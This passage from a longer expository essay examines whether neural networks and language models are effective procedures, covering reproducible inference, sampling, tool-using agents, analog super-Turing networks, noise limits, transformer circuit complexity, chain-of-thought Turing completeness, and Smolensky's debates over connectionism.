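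A written procedure can easily leave out something that affects the result. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested two widely used serving programs in the modes meant to keep results consistent. With one small model, every configuration they tried still gave mismatches, for instance when the program processed a prompt in pieces rather than all at once. Their own program passed all 5,488 comparisons. They also gave computer-checked proofs, which assume the compiler is correct, that their program's scores depend only on the fixed configuration and the tokens so far. That configuration consists of the weights, the number formats and every detail of the platform that affects a value, which is what a complete written procedure would contain.

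### Random sampling

To choose a token at random, a program turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token. If "cat" has probability 0.7 and "dog" 0.3, the program takes a number between 0 and 1 and writes "cat" if the number is below 0.7 and "dog" otherwise. When the number comes from a fixed formula, the listing must include the formula and its starting value, the seed. Qin and colleagues treat drawing a token as a calculation from the scores and the formula's current state.

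A procedure that specifies the seed must still specify the order of addition. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) reports that image generators running on GPUs can give different results from the same seed, because the results also depend on the batch.

A clerk can follow the instruction "take a random number", but if the number comes from a truly random physical source, the instruction doesn't determine the result. One remedy is to write the random numbers on a sheet beforehand and make the sheet an input. The listing is then an effective procedure for a function of the prompt and the sheet. Another remedy is to have the clerk calculate the probability of a given reply instead of producing one, which requires no random numbers. If the first token has probability 0.7 and the second has probability 0.5 given the first, the two-token reply has probability 0.35.

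In 1956, Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro showed that a machine that tosses a fair coin can't compute anything an ordinary Turing machine can't. Suppose a coin-tossing machine gives the right answer with probability above one half for every input. An ordinary machine can find that answer by going through all possible sequences of tosses, shortest first, and adding up the probability of each answer until one answer's total passes one half. The result fails for a coin whose bias is an uncomputable number, because enough tosses would reveal the bias digit by digit.

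The theorem has limited relevance to chatbots because it concerns questions for which one answer has a probability above one half, and hardly any particular paragraph of text is that probable. For sampled text, either the sheet of random numbers or the calculation of probabilities completes the listing.

### Tools and other outside inputs

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly runs a language model and carries out the actions specified in its output, such as a calculation or a web search. A calculator is easy to add to the listing because its rules are also an effective procedure. Web searches are harder to include because their results may depend on pages that don't exist when the listing is written, so the clerk has to stop, wait for the reply and copy it in. Turing's 1936 paper described machines of this sort, which he called choice machines because at certain points they cannot continue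 until someone outside the machine makes a choice.

For such an agent, the listing specifies the next output given everything the agent has received so far. It specifies the full sequence of events only if someone also supplies a complete record of the replies the agent receives.

Even a model without tools can have an outside input that nobody notices. One model that Cooper and colleagues tested has a template that adds the current date to every prompt. When a series of tests ran past midnight, the date changed, and up to 37.6% of the prompts gave different results on different chips, which at first looked like a hardware problem. The researchers fixed the date for all their reported experiments. A listing therefore has to start from the exact tokens the network receives, which can include more than the user typed.

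Adding external memory raises a different problem, because the computation may never end. *Large Language Models and the Extended Church-Turing Thesis* (Wiedermann and van Leeuwen, 2024) describes a result by Dale Schuurmans, who connected a language model to an external memory that it could read and write. With the model's weights unchanged, the combination could simulate a universal Turing machine, one that can imitate any other. The model served as the machine's table of rules and the memory as its tape. Turing machines can run forever, so an agent with unlimited memory can too, and a person following the written-out procedure would then never reach a result. Unless the procedure limits the number of steps, it is effective only for the inputs on which the agent stops.

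### Whether the listing is an algorithm

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "algorithm" and "effective method" to mean the same thing, and says that ChatGPT implements effective methods that produce useful answers to many kinds of question. This is right if the methods are for computing the network's own outputs, but too strong if they are for answering questions, because giving useful answers much of the time does not make a method effective.

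Burgin and Dodig-Crnkovic (2013), in *Typologies of Computation viewed through the Prism of Computational Models*, list neural networks with fixed weights among many mathematical models of algorithms. Their notion of an algorithm is much wider than that of an effective procedure, since the list also includes Turing machines with oracles, which can consult a source of answers that no procedure could work out. They also describe a neural network as a distributed computation, with a separate algorithm controlling each neighbourhood, whereas the written-out procedure is a single sequence of steps for one person. Their classification therefore supports calling a network algorithmic, but does not show that the written-out procedure is the algorithm the network runs.

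One objection to both is that a list of weights is an algorithm in name only, because following it would not explain the network. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen make a similar point about another kind of listing. They argue that a fixed language model is equivalent to a finite-state transducer, a device with finitely many states that reads an input and writes an output. For a model with billions of weights, the device would need an astronomical number of states, and they call it "incredibly complex and opaque" and less informative than the network's own architecture. Their proof uses the Church-Turing thesis to obtain a Turing machine for the model, which is the circular step described earlier. The list of weights would provide a Turing machine without relying on the thesis.

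Kratsios and colleagues give a method for turning a circuit, a diagram of elementary operations, into a network of units that compute max(0, x). The method replaces each operation with a small group of units, and on a digital computer the network matches the circuit exactly. Converting an algorithm for finding shortest paths this way gives a list of weights that carries out a well-understood algorithm operation by operation, so a trained network's list can't be opaque simply because it consists of weights. The trained list has the same form, but it comes without a circuit that shows what each group of units is for. The four conditions for an effective procedure don't settle whether such a list is short enough to count as an algorithm.

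## How much neural networks can compute, compared with Turing machines

A network on a digital computer stores its numbers to a fixed number of digits, so someone can write it out as an effective procedure. Theorists also study idealised networks with exact numbers, unlimited running time or unlimited text. Some of these compute less than a Turing machine, some exactly as much, and some more. The differences come almost entirely from how precise the numbers are and how long the network runs, rather than from its being a neural network.

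### A tape inside one number

Kleene's nerve nets have finitely many states because each neuron either fires or does not. A unit that can take any value between 0 and 1 can hold much more information. In *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, Siegelmann and Sontag (1992) built a complete Turing machine from a fixed number of such units. Their networks are recurrent, meaning that units feed back into one another, so a network can run for as many time steps as a calculation needs. Each unit takes a weighted total of its inputs and applies a function σ that turns negative totals into 0 and totals above 1 into 1, and leaves the rest unchanged.

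The construction cuts the tape in two at the head. Each half works as a stack, a pile of symbols in which only the top one is within reach, with the symbols nearest the head on top. When the head moves one square, a symbol passes from the top of one stack to the top of the other. A single unit stores a whole stack of bits b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on, counted from the top, as the number

q = (2b₁ + 1)/4 + (2b₂ + 1)/4² + (2b₃ + 1)/4³ + …

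An empty stack is 0. In base 4, each 0 in the stack becomes the digit 1 and each 1 becomes the digit 3. Costa and Leong (2013), in *The ARNN model relativises P = NP and P ≠ NP*, give the stack operations in this form:

top = σ(4q − 2)

pop: new q = σ(4q − (2 × top + 1))

push b: new q = σ(q/4 + (2b + 1)/4)

The stack 1, 0, 1, with the top first, has the code 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 55/64. Then 4q − 2 is 23/16, which is above 1, so σ gives 1, the top symbol. Popping it gives 4 × 55/64 − 3 = 7/16, which is 1/4 + 3/16, the code of 0, 1. Now 4q − 2 is −1/4, so σ gives 0, the new top symbol. Pushing the 1 back gives 7/64 + 3/4 = 55/64, the original code.

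Ordinary binary would not work here, because a unit whose output changes gradually could not distinguish some stacks. For example, the stacks 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 1, 1, 1 would have the codes 0.1000 and 0.0111, and longer stacks of this kind would have codes arbitrarily close together. In the base-4 code, a stack with 0 on top always has a code below 1/2, and one with 1 on top always has a code of at least 3/4.

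Further units hold the machine's state and its table of rules, and they switch off an operation by sending its unit a large negative input. Weighted sums are enough, although Jordan Pollack had conjectured that a network of this kind needs units that multiply activations together. Simulating a universal Turing machine takes at most 1,058 units, and the network simulates T steps of a Turing machine in about 4T steps plus a time proportional to the length of the input. Because all the weights are fractions, a Turing machine can also do the network's arithmetic exactly. Networks with fractional weights and Turing machines therefore compute the same functions.

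The network needs more numerical precision as its tape grows. A stack of n symbols is encoded as a fraction with denominator 4ⁿ, or 2²ⁿ. The numerator is odd because the last base-4 digit is 1 or 3, so the fraction doesn't simplify and needs exactly 2n binary places, two for each symbol. For example, 55/64 is 0.110111 in binary, where the pairs 11, 01 and 11 stand for 1, 0 and 1. A standard 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant bits, enough for a stack of 26 symbols. At any fixed precision, the network has finitely many states and can compute no more than a finite automaton can.

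Siegelmann and Sontag point out that, even given all the weights, no effective procedure can decide for every network that computes with exact numbers whether a given unit ever takes the value 0, or whether the network's state ever stops changing. Such a procedure would also decide which Turing machines halt.

### Weights with infinitely many digits

The power of these recurrent networks depends on which weights are allowed. "Polynomial time" in the table means the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the input's length. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that Turing machines can answer in polynomial time.

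| Weights | With unlimited time | In polynomial time |
|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers | Whatever finite automata can do | The same |
| Fractions | Whatever Turing machines can do | P |
| Any real numbers | Every yes-or-no question about strings of symbols | P/poly |

The stack code shows how a weight can hold the answers to an uncomputable question. Number the Turing machines 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let hₙ be 1 if machine n eventually stops and 0 if it does not. The number

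r = (2h₁ + 1)/4 + (2h₂ + 1)/4² + (2h₃ + 1)/4³ + …

is the code of an infinite stack. A network with r among its weights can load it into a unit, pop n − 1 symbols and read off whether machine n halts. This is slow, because a machine number with only 20 binary digits may require a million pops.

*Analog computation Via Neural Networks* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1993) shows that the network can answer exactly the questions in P/poly in polynomial time. A question is in P/poly if a Turing machine can answer it in polynomial time with advice, a string of polynomial length that may depend on the input's length but not on the input itself. The advice need not be computable. In the paper's construction, one weight encodes a logic circuit for every input length, and the network extracts the right circuit and simulates it. The paper also shows that almost every question still takes these networks exponential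 time, and that they are unlikely to solve NP-hard search problems in polynomial time.

The logician Davis (2002), in *Precision and Turing-computability*, objected that the extra power comes only from what someone has put into the weights. The weights are in effect inputs, so a model that allows arbitrary inputs will produce arbitrary outputs. For example, nobody could write down the digits of r without already knowing which machines halt.

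Davis was answering José Félix Costa, who had pointed out that the inputs themselves are finite and ordinary and that the interesting result is the exact match with P/poly. Costa had added that he was not claiming anyone could build such a computer. The match survives Davis's objection, but P/poly is itself a class defined by outside help. Costa and Leong later proved that a real weight can be treated as an oracle, and they agreed that the results don't mean anyone can set the weights to compute beyond Turing's limit. Siegelmann's later work with José Balcázar and Ricard Gavaldà also fits Davis's reading. They measured how much information the weights contain and found an infinite series of classes between P and P/poly, in which computing power rises with that information.

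Siegelmann (2003), in *Neural and Super-Turing Computing*, replied that constants in nature have their effects whether or not anyone can measure them. The planets move according to the exact value of the gravitational constant, not a physicist's estimate. A network also does not need all the digits of a weight at once. Up to step q of a computation, only a number of digits proportional to q can affect the result, so a system could learn more digits as it went along and still exceed Turing's limit.

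The fact about digits seems to help Davis more. Any finished run used only finitely many digits, so a network with suitable fractions for weights would have behaved identically, and no experiment could tell the two apart. Davis argued similarly in *Why there is no such discipline as hypercomputation* that no finite amount of data can distinguish a computable sequence from an uncomputable one. Learning the digits gradually would help only if they came from an uncomputable source. A training program on a digital computer gives every weight finitely many digits, so it cannot produce a weight like r.

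### Noise

Physical quantities fluctuate, and the stack code is very sensitive to small errors. Changing the tenth symbol changes the code by 2/4¹⁰, or about two millionths, so an error of one millionth makes everything below roughly the tenth symbol unreliable. Each pop multiplies the whole number by four, including the error.

In *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, Maass and Orponen proved that arbitrarily small noise reduces recurrent neural networks to the power of finite automata, however they encode information, even with real weights and unlimited time. The result holds even if the network only has to be right with a probability some fixed margin above one half. The theorem needs a mild condition on the noise, roughly that its probabilities vary smoothly. If the noise also never exceeds a small enough limit, some network can do the task of any given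 finite automaton without error.

Gaussian (bell-curve) noise has no such limit, and its effect is more severe. Maass and Sontag showed in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets* that a recurrent network with Gaussian noise cannot determine whether strings of arbitrary length begin with 0. At every step, there is a small probability c that the noise puts the network in a state unrelated to its past. Any difference made by the first symbol is therefore multiplied by at most 1 − c at each step. If c were 0.01, less than one part in 20,000 of that difference would remain after 1,000 steps. For long inputs, the answer can depend only on the last r symbols, where r is fixed for each network, so a network can still determine whether a string ends with 0.

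Siegelmann accepts that whether a noisy network can compute more than a Turing machine depends on the kind of noise. A network with fractional weights still can if its only randomness is a coin with an uncomputable bias. But Ben-Hur, Roitershtein and Siegelmann (2003) extended the negative results in *On probabilistic analog automata* and found that noise meeting very mild conditions limits a network to what finite automata can do. Anyone arguing that brains or analog chips exceed Turing machines would therefore need to show both that they contain uncomputable quantities and that the noise leaves the digits of those quantities readable. Digital chips tolerate noise by treating one range of voltages as 0 and another as 1, which discards the extra digits.

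### Revising answers and responding to the world

A system can go beyond effective procedures without any uncomputable number if it doesn't have to signal when it has finished. In the mid-1960s E. Mark Gold and Hilary Putnam independently studied procedures that may change their answers. To find out whether a Turing machine halts, such a procedure first answers "no" and then simulates the machine, changing the answer to "yes" if the simulation stops. It changes its answer at most once and always ends up with the right one. However, someone who sees a "no" can never be sure it is final, so this is not an effective procedure for the halting function. The accelerating machine described earlier differs only in completing its infinitely many steps in two minutes.

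The answers of a network that never stops learning might likewise converge on an uncomputable function, even though a person could calculate each answer by rote, applying the training rules and the network's own rules to the data so far. This cannot happen once the weights are fixed.

Peter Wegner argued in 1997 that interaction is more powerful than algorithms, and he and Dina Goldin later concluded that Turing machines don't model all of computation. An ordinary Turing machine has its whole input on the tape before it starts, whereas what a self-driving car's cameras record next depends partly on how the car has just steered. No function from a complete input to a final output therefore describes the car's job.

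The standard reply is that the last point is true but doesn't affect the Church-Turing thesis. A written procedure can still give the car's next command from everything received so far, as it can for an AI agent that searches the web. If the surroundings are computable, a Turing machine can simulate them together with the car. If they are not, the uncomputable part comes from outside, as with an uncomputable weight. Wegner and Goldin have a good case that interactive systems need a richer description than a single function, but that is different from claiming that these systems compute more than Turing machines.

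### What a transformer can compute in one pass

The recurrent networks above can run for any number of steps, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so one pass takes a fixed number of stages however long the text is. William Merrill, Ashish Sabharwal and others showed that this limits a single pass to problems that shallow circuits can solve, as Li and Wang (2025) recount in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*.

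The relevant class is TC⁰, the set of problems that circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows only polynomially with the length of the input. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. An attention head mostly multiplies numbers and adds up the results over all positions, and majority gates can add a long list of numbers in a fixed number of layers. A circuit for the whole transformer therefore has a fixed number of layers. This argument holds if the numbers inside the network have at most about as many digits as it takes to write down the length of the text.

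TC⁰ includes checking whether a string has an odd number of 1s, but tracking a ball under five cups appears to lie outside it. The task is to find where the ball ends up after a list of swaps, such as "cups 2 and 5". A finite automaton with five states can do this by reading the list one swap at a time. A circuit can do it faster by combining neighbouring swaps into pairs, then the pairs into fours, and so on, so that 1,000 swaps take about ten rounds. The number of rounds still grows with the length of the list. The task is as hard as any in NC¹, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the input's length.

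If TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, no transformer of fixed depth can track the ball in one pass through lists of every length. Complexity theorists have long believed that TC⁰ is smaller, but the limits on transformers depend on that assumption. Merrill and Sabharwal later found, in work that Li and Wang also describe, that transformers can do everything finite automata can do if the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length.

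### What written steps add

A transformer that writes intermediate results can easily track the ball. It writes the ball's new position after each swap, so each pass only has to read one position and apply one swap. Transformers can solve every problem in P if they can write polynomially many steps. The claim that a single pass cannot do this again depends on the assumption that TC⁰ is smaller than P, which appears to be unproved.

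With unlimited steps, transformers are Turing complete, which means for every Turing machine there is a transformer that simulates it. Jorge Pérez and colleagues published a proof in 2021. In a common form of the proof, the transformer writes one token for each step of the machine, recording the new state, the symbol written and the direction of the move. Consider the machine that adds 1 to 1011. Its first three tokens record "carry, 0, left", "carry, 0, left" and "return, 1, right". The head started on the fourth square, and adding up the moves puts it on the third. The input has a 1 there, but the second token records that the machine replaced it with a 0. To get the current symbol, the transformer must therefore use attention to find the latest token that records a write to that square, and use the input symbol only if there is none.

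This method needs numbers precise enough to tell all the positions apart, so precision has to grow with the length of the run. A million positions need about 20 bits. The method also needs the whole history to stay in the context window, the stretch of text that the network can process at once. Li and Wang removed both requirements by simulating a Post machine, which stores its tape as a queue. At each step the machine reads the symbol at the front of the queue and writes one at the rear. In the transformer, the front of the queue is the oldest token in the context window and the rear is the newest. An attention head attends to the oldest token, which is a fixed distance back, and ordinary units look up what to write next. The number of weights and their precision stay the same for inputs of any length, but the window and the code that marks how far back a token lies have to grow.

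The window needs to be about as long as the tape the machine uses, not as long as its run. Li and Wang proved that fixed-size transformers with windows of polynomial length solve exactly the problems in PSPACE, those that a Turing machine can solve with a polynomial amount of tape. Written steps certainly add power here, because simulating one pass of a fixed transformer takes very little memory, and a theorem shows that Turing machines with polynomial memory can solve problems that those with so little cannot. By contrast, Zhou and Lu's *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (October 2026) still needed the caveat "unless P = PSPACE" for a transformer that keeps a polynomially long text in full view, which can solve only problems in P.

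The queue makes the simulation slow because the tape may have to go all the way round before the machine can reach a neighbouring square. *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (2025) reports that each machine step takes at least on the order of one written token per square of tape. A run of a million steps on 1,000 squares would take around a billion tokens. A later construction, which Zhou and Lu describe, divides the tape among several levels of queues. With three levels, the number of tokens per step falls to about the cube root of the number of squares, here 10, apart from constant factors. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses about one token per machine step and weights limited to three values, but the number of layers has to grow with the logarithm of the running time.

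Zhou and Lu's own transformers pass each token through the same layers several times before writing the next token. With ten passes per token, the window and the written text both shrink about tenfold, and the text shows only every tenth state of the simulated machine, although the network still goes through the states in between. The theorem assumes that the network's memory holds the right values at the start, and Zhou and Lu do not prove that reading an ordinary prompt would put them there. They also conjecture that such computations would be hard to train, because standard training corrects only the written tokens.

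A deployed model has a maximum context window, so it has only finitely many states, as Wiedermann and van Leeuwen pointed out. If each new token depends only on the last w tokens, and the model always outputs the highest-scoring of V possible tokens, it must stop or begin to repeat itself within about Vʷ tokens. With 100,000 possible tokens and a window of 100,000, that number has half a million digits. A laptop also has finitely many states, because its memory is fixed, and this hardly limits what either can do in practice.

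### What training finds

All these proofs use hand-chosen weights. They show that a network with certain abilities exists, but not that training would produce it. Kratsios and colleagues state this limitation explicitly in their work on turning circuits into networks, where they assume unlimited perfect data and idealised training.

William Hesse proved in 2001 that division is in TC⁰, so the circuit bound does not imply that a transformer with enough layers needs to write out intermediate steps to divide. Yet the one-layer network that Qiu and colleagues trained nearly always failed at multi-digit division without such steps. Hesse's theorem does not show whether the network failed because of its single layer, its training or both.

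In other cases a network can represent a rule that training rarely finds. Suppose a string of bits is labelled 1 if an unknown set of positions contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. Goel, Kakade and colleagues (2022) note in *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Succinct Learning Algorithms* that a two-layer network can compute any such rule, but that training by small adjustments to the weights struggles to learn it. The likely reason is that a nearly correct guess does no better than chance. A guess that includes nine of the ten relevant positions agrees with the correct rule on exactly half of all strings, so the error doesn't show which adjustments would improve it. A person with a pencil can find the positions by treating each example as an equation and eliminating unknowns.

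Goel and colleagues designed a network that provably learns such rules. It reuses a small set of weights, so random starting values have a reasonable chance of encoding a short learning program, and it keeps the starting values that do best on test examples. Goel and colleagues do not expect the design to be practical, because the constants in the analysis are far too large.

Even if a learner identified a function from examples of its inputs and outputs, it would not know which steps produced the outputs. Gold proved in 1967 that no learner can eventually identify every computable function from such examples. Papazov and Flammarion showed that this becomes possible if each example also includes a rough upper limit on the time the calculation took, but the learner still identifies only the function. The two Turing machines for adding 1 that were compared earlier always give the same output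 after the same number of moves, so a learner could never tell from examples of this kind which machine had produced them. It could tell if the examples also included the tape after each move, and for a number ending in 1 the first move would be enough.

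## Whether rules about concepts can describe a network exactly

A description is at the conceptual level if it uses the concepts people use for the task. The rules of long division are at this level, since every step concerns a digit, a quotient or a remainder. A network's weights give exact rules for its activations, but those rules are not stated in terms of digits, words or anything else the task is about. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) argued that conceptual rules can only approximate much of what networks do. Connectionism is the approach that models the mind with neural networks.

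### Smolensky's position

Smolensky starts from effective procedures. Laws and scientific methods are stated as explicit instructions so that different people, including novices, can follow them reliably, and he regards Turing's theory as formalizing such instructions. He calls the part of the mind that follows them the conscious rule interpreter, and he assigns skilled performance, such as fluent speech or an expert's hunch about a physics problem, to an "intuitive processor". Smolensky rejected the assumption, which most cognitive scientists had made, that intuition also follows rules about familiar concepts, but unconsciously.

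In his alternative, the state of the intuitive processor is a list of activations that change according to numerical equations. Concepts have a "distributed representation": each concept corresponds to a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in many such patterns. Complete, formal and precise descriptions are then generally tractable only at the level of the units. People can still describe the system in terms of concepts, but their description will leave out some of the processing, be only qualitative, or hold only under idealised conditions.

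None of this conflicts with the Church-Turing thesis. Smolensky grants that conventional computers and networks can simulate each other, and he calls it a "nonissue" which machine a mental program is written for. He wrote in *Cognition* in 2012 that the symbols in a program that simulates a network refer to things like the fifth activation value, not to concepts such as cream. Two critics objected in 1988 that a consistent mapping from patterns to concepts would, in principle, yield an exact conceptual account. Smolensky replied that they had ignored the word "tractable". Such an account may exist but still be useless for prediction or explanation.

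One of his examples is a network that answers questions about a simple electric circuit, such as how the voltages change if a resistance increases. Some units represent whether each quantity goes up, goes down or stays the same. Others represent combinations of changes that the laws of physics allow, and no single unit contains Ohm's law. The network updates its units hundreds of times while it settles on the combination that best fits the question. If the question has exactly one answer and the network has unlimited time, it provably gives the answer the laws require. With less time it is more likely to make mistakes, and if the question contains contradictory information, it satisfies as many constraints as it can.

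Ohm's law therefore describes what the network does under ideal conditions, but predicting its mistakes requires the equations for the units. Smolensky compares the two levels to Newtonian and quantum mechanics, since Newton's laws are indispensable for everyday objects but not exactly true. The comparison is fair for this network. However, he and Mary Riley built the network's knowledge in by hand, so the example shows how a network can work but not what training tends to produce.

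### Two symbols in four numbers

Smolensky later showed how a network can compute a function of symbols without operating on symbols. His method uses the tensor product, which here just means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in another. Each symbol gets a vector, and so does each position in the string. For example:

A = (1, 2) and B = (3, 1)

first = (1, 1) and second = (1, −1)

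Putting A in first position gives (1, 1, 2, 2), and putting B in second position gives (3, −3, 1, −1). Adding these gives the vector for the whole string:

AB = (4, −2, 3, 1)

All four numbers help to store both symbols. Half the sum of each pair of numbers gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and (3 + 1)/2 = 2, which is the first symbol, A. Half the difference gives (4 + 2)/2 = 3 and (3 − 1)/2 = 1, which is the second symbol, B.

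The string BA is represented as (4, 2, 3, −1), which differs from AB only in the signs of the second and fourth numbers. A single layer of units can therefore reverse the string by changing those two signs, and the same weights reverse any other pair of symbols. A clerk who reversed the string by rote would copy A somewhere else, move B into its place and then write A after it. The network computes the same function without these intermediate steps. Smolensky concludes more generally that symbols can describe the function with complete precision, but not the process that computes it.

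Smolensky's *Subsymbolic Computation Theory for the Human Intuitive Processor*, also from 2012, extends the method to trees, the branching structures that linguists use for sentences. Multiplying by fixed weights can replace every symbol in a tree with another, build a tree from two smaller ones or extract one of its branches. It can also swap the left and right branches at every fork, which a programmer would normally do with a procedure that calls itself at each fork. Each level of the tree needs twice as many units as the level above, so if a symbol takes two units, the tenth level below the top takes 2,048. Trees of unlimited depth would need infinitely many units, although a finite formula could still specify the weights.

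Most activation vectors do not correspond to any string. The vector (4, 0, 3, 0) lies halfway between AB and BA, and decoding it gives (2, 1.5) in both positions, an equal mixture of A and B. Such mixtures can arise when a network searches for a grammatical sentence. Smolensky turns a rule such as "no singular verb with a plural subject" into a weighted penalty, and the network searches for the state with the best overall score. Where rules conflict, a mixture can score better than any real tree. He therefore adds a second process that pulls the activations towards vectors that stand for real trees and gradually overpowers the search. The network then outputs a tree that a grammar can describe, but it may first pass through states that match no arrangement of symbols.

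### Structured thought and mere implementation

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that networks cannot explain how people think unless they work like ordinary symbol-processing programs. Thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. We would expect this if thoughts are arrangements of symbols and mental processes respond to the arrangement. But it is just as easy to build a network that can represent only the first thought as one that can represent both, so being a network does not explain why the two abilities go together.

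A designer could give a network structured representations and processes that respond to the structure. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that such a network would be systematic, but said it would merely implement a symbol system, so psychologists could ignore the network just as programmers usually ignore the chip that runs their program. The philosophers Louise Antony and Joseph Levine put the same dilemma to Smolensky in a commentary on his article. They argued that if the symbolic structure helps to explain what the network does, the network implements a symbolic process, and otherwise the structure appears by accident.

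Smolensky replied that there is another possibility, which he calls refinement. The higher-level laws then follow from the lower-level ones only approximately and only in certain circumstances, whereas implementation guarantees that the higher-level description is exact. The higher-level laws still explain something, because the lower-level theory shows why they hold and where they fail. The circuit network fits this description well. Its agreement with Ohm's law isn't a coincidence, but the law doesn't describe the network's steps.

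The four-number code shows that systematicity can come from the way a network represents things. As vectors, AA is (2, 0, 4, 0) and BB is (6, 0, 2, 0), and AA + BB = AB + BA. Therefore, if a layer that only multiplies by fixed weights and adds can reverse three of the four possible strings, it must also reverse the fourth. This gives Fodor and Pylyshyn part of what they asked for. But the guarantee depends on the code, and nothing about networks in general makes training find a code like this.

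Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that the written string AB actually contains the symbol A, which can have effects, whereas a tensor product contains A only in the sense that an analyst can calculate it. This is true of (4, −2, 3, 1), but it weakens the charge of mere implementation, because the layer reverses the string correctly without A ever being present as a separate item to move.

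In that example every string yields the same A, but ordinary concepts may not be so consistent. Pylyshyn suggested finding a network's representation of coffee by subtracting its representation of "cup without coffee" from that of "cup with coffee". Smolensky imagined a network with units for features such as a burnt smell and brown liquid touching porcelain. In that network, the subtraction leaves a pattern for coffee in a cup, while starting with coffee in a can or on a tree leaves different patterns. These patterns are similar but not identical, so a rule about coffee will fit some cases better than others.

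McCarthy (1987), in *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism*, was more concerned with what knowledge networks can hold than with how exactly people can describe them. Smolensky discusses a network that works with 40 features of rooms. Given that a room has a ceiling and an oven, it infers a coffee cup but no fireplace. McCarthy pointed out that each feature describes a single room, so the network cannot represent how rooms are related, such as the fact that a butler's pantry lies between the kitchen and the dining room. Learning about pantries might require an entirely new network. He also noted that an English speaker who hears that Q is pronounced "ch" and X "sh" in Chinese names can use this at once, without readjusting thousands of connections. He contrasted this with NETtalk, which needed long training of its 20,000 weights to read English aloud.

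The example of the Chinese names is now much weaker, because current language models can follow such an instruction in a prompt while their weights stay fixed. Smolensky had described how a network might do this by storing a verbal rule as a pattern of activity that then guides it step by step. He acknowledged that most networks of the time could not do that. McCarthy conjectured that even creativity can be programmed with symbols, but he gave no argument for it there.

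The philosopher Stephen Stich thought Smolensky's view had more radical consequences than Smolensky did. In *From connectionism to eliminativism*, Stich argued that if exact laws exist only at the level of units, mental symbols may turn out not to exist. He compared them to caloric, the fluid that eighteenth-century chemists thought heat was. Theories of caloric made increasingly good predictions until physicists explained heat better by the motion of molecules and concluded that caloric did not exist. Stich also imagined retraining a network to answer "no" instead of "yes" when asked whether the hippie touched the debutante. The retraining changes weights throughout the network, and generally no identifiable group of units represents the proposition both before and after.

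Stich admits that a false theory can still be about real things, as Ptolemy's theory was about the planets. Whether symbols are real like planets or nonexistent like caloric depends on whether the new theory contains anything they could be identified with, which he calls a judgement call. The four-number network contains a good candidate, since a fixed calculation recovers A from any string that contains it. Distributed representation alone therefore doesn't rule out symbols. Stich would need to show that the patterns in a particular network are too irregular to be identified with them.

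### Transitions between thoughts

In 1950, Turing discussed the argument that people cannot be machines because no set of rules tells a person what to do in every situation. He replied that the argument confuses rules of conduct with laws of behaviour. Rules of conduct are precepts such as "stop if you see red lights", which people can be aware of and act on. Laws of behaviour are laws of nature applied to a person's body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". A machine needs complete laws of behaviour, and people may have these even if they lack complete rules of conduct.

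A trained network has complete laws of behaviour in this sense, because its weights and the rules for using them determine what it does. Smolensky and his critics disagree about whether it also has something like complete rules of conduct. Smolensky reads Turing's laws of behaviour as statements in an expert's own concepts, like those programmers later wrote into expert systems. This reading doesn't fit Turing's examples, in which a statement that a person could consult and follow is a rule of conduct.

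Turing also warned against concluding too quickly that there are no laws to find. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that took one sixteen-digit number and returned another, and he defied anyone to predict new outputs by studying earlier ones. Later in the paper he observed that the teacher of a learning machine will often know very little about what happens inside it, but may still be able to predict its behaviour to some extent. With ordinary programs, by contrast, people aim to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment.

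The philosophers Terence Horgan and John Tienson agreed with Fodor and Pylyshyn that thoughts have structure but disagreed about how one thought leads to another. In *Connectionism and the Philosophy of Psychology* (1996), they argued that the transitions between thoughts need not follow any programmable rules stated in terms of what the thoughts represent, even if the underlying network is computable. One of their main reasons was that almost any belief can turn out to be relevant to a conclusion, and nobody had managed to write rules that pick out the relevant ones.

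A rule for the thoughts sometimes follows from the rule for the network. Suppose someone can calculate which thought goes with any activation state, and can find an activation state for any thought. Suppose also that all the states that go with one thought lead to the same next thought. To work out what follows a thought, the person finds a state for it, runs the network for one step and calculates which thought goes with the new state. The transitions between thoughts are then computable, although the calculation uses activations.

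This method fails if states with the same thought can lead to different thoughts. For example, a network's state might be one number x, at least 0 and less than 1. The network has thought P if x is below 1/2 and thought Q otherwise. At each step it doubles x and, if the result is 1 or more, subtracts 1. If x is 0.2, the next value is 0.4 and the network stays with P. If x is 0.4, the next value is 0.8 and it moves to Q. So no rule that starts from P alone can determine the next thought, even though the rule for x is simple.

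Distinguishing more thoughts only delays the problem. If P is split at 1/4, the lower half always leads to P and the upper half to Q, but predicting the thought after that requires splitting each half again. Predicting each further step requires one more binary digit of x. A description detailed enough to predict every transition would give the exact value of x, and so would no longer be about thoughts.

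Horgan and Tienson's claim therefore holds as a claim about what is possible. But some rule must exist for a network on digital hardware with a limit on its input, because the network has finitely many states. If each thought determines the next, a finite table can list the transitions. If not, a table can still list which thoughts may follow each one. Such a table may be far too long to use, so it would not be the kind of tractable rule that interested Horgan and Tienson. However, they have not shown that human thought or any trained network is like the example with x. The failure to find rules for relevance is weak evidence, for the reason Turing gave.

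### Special-purpose and general steps

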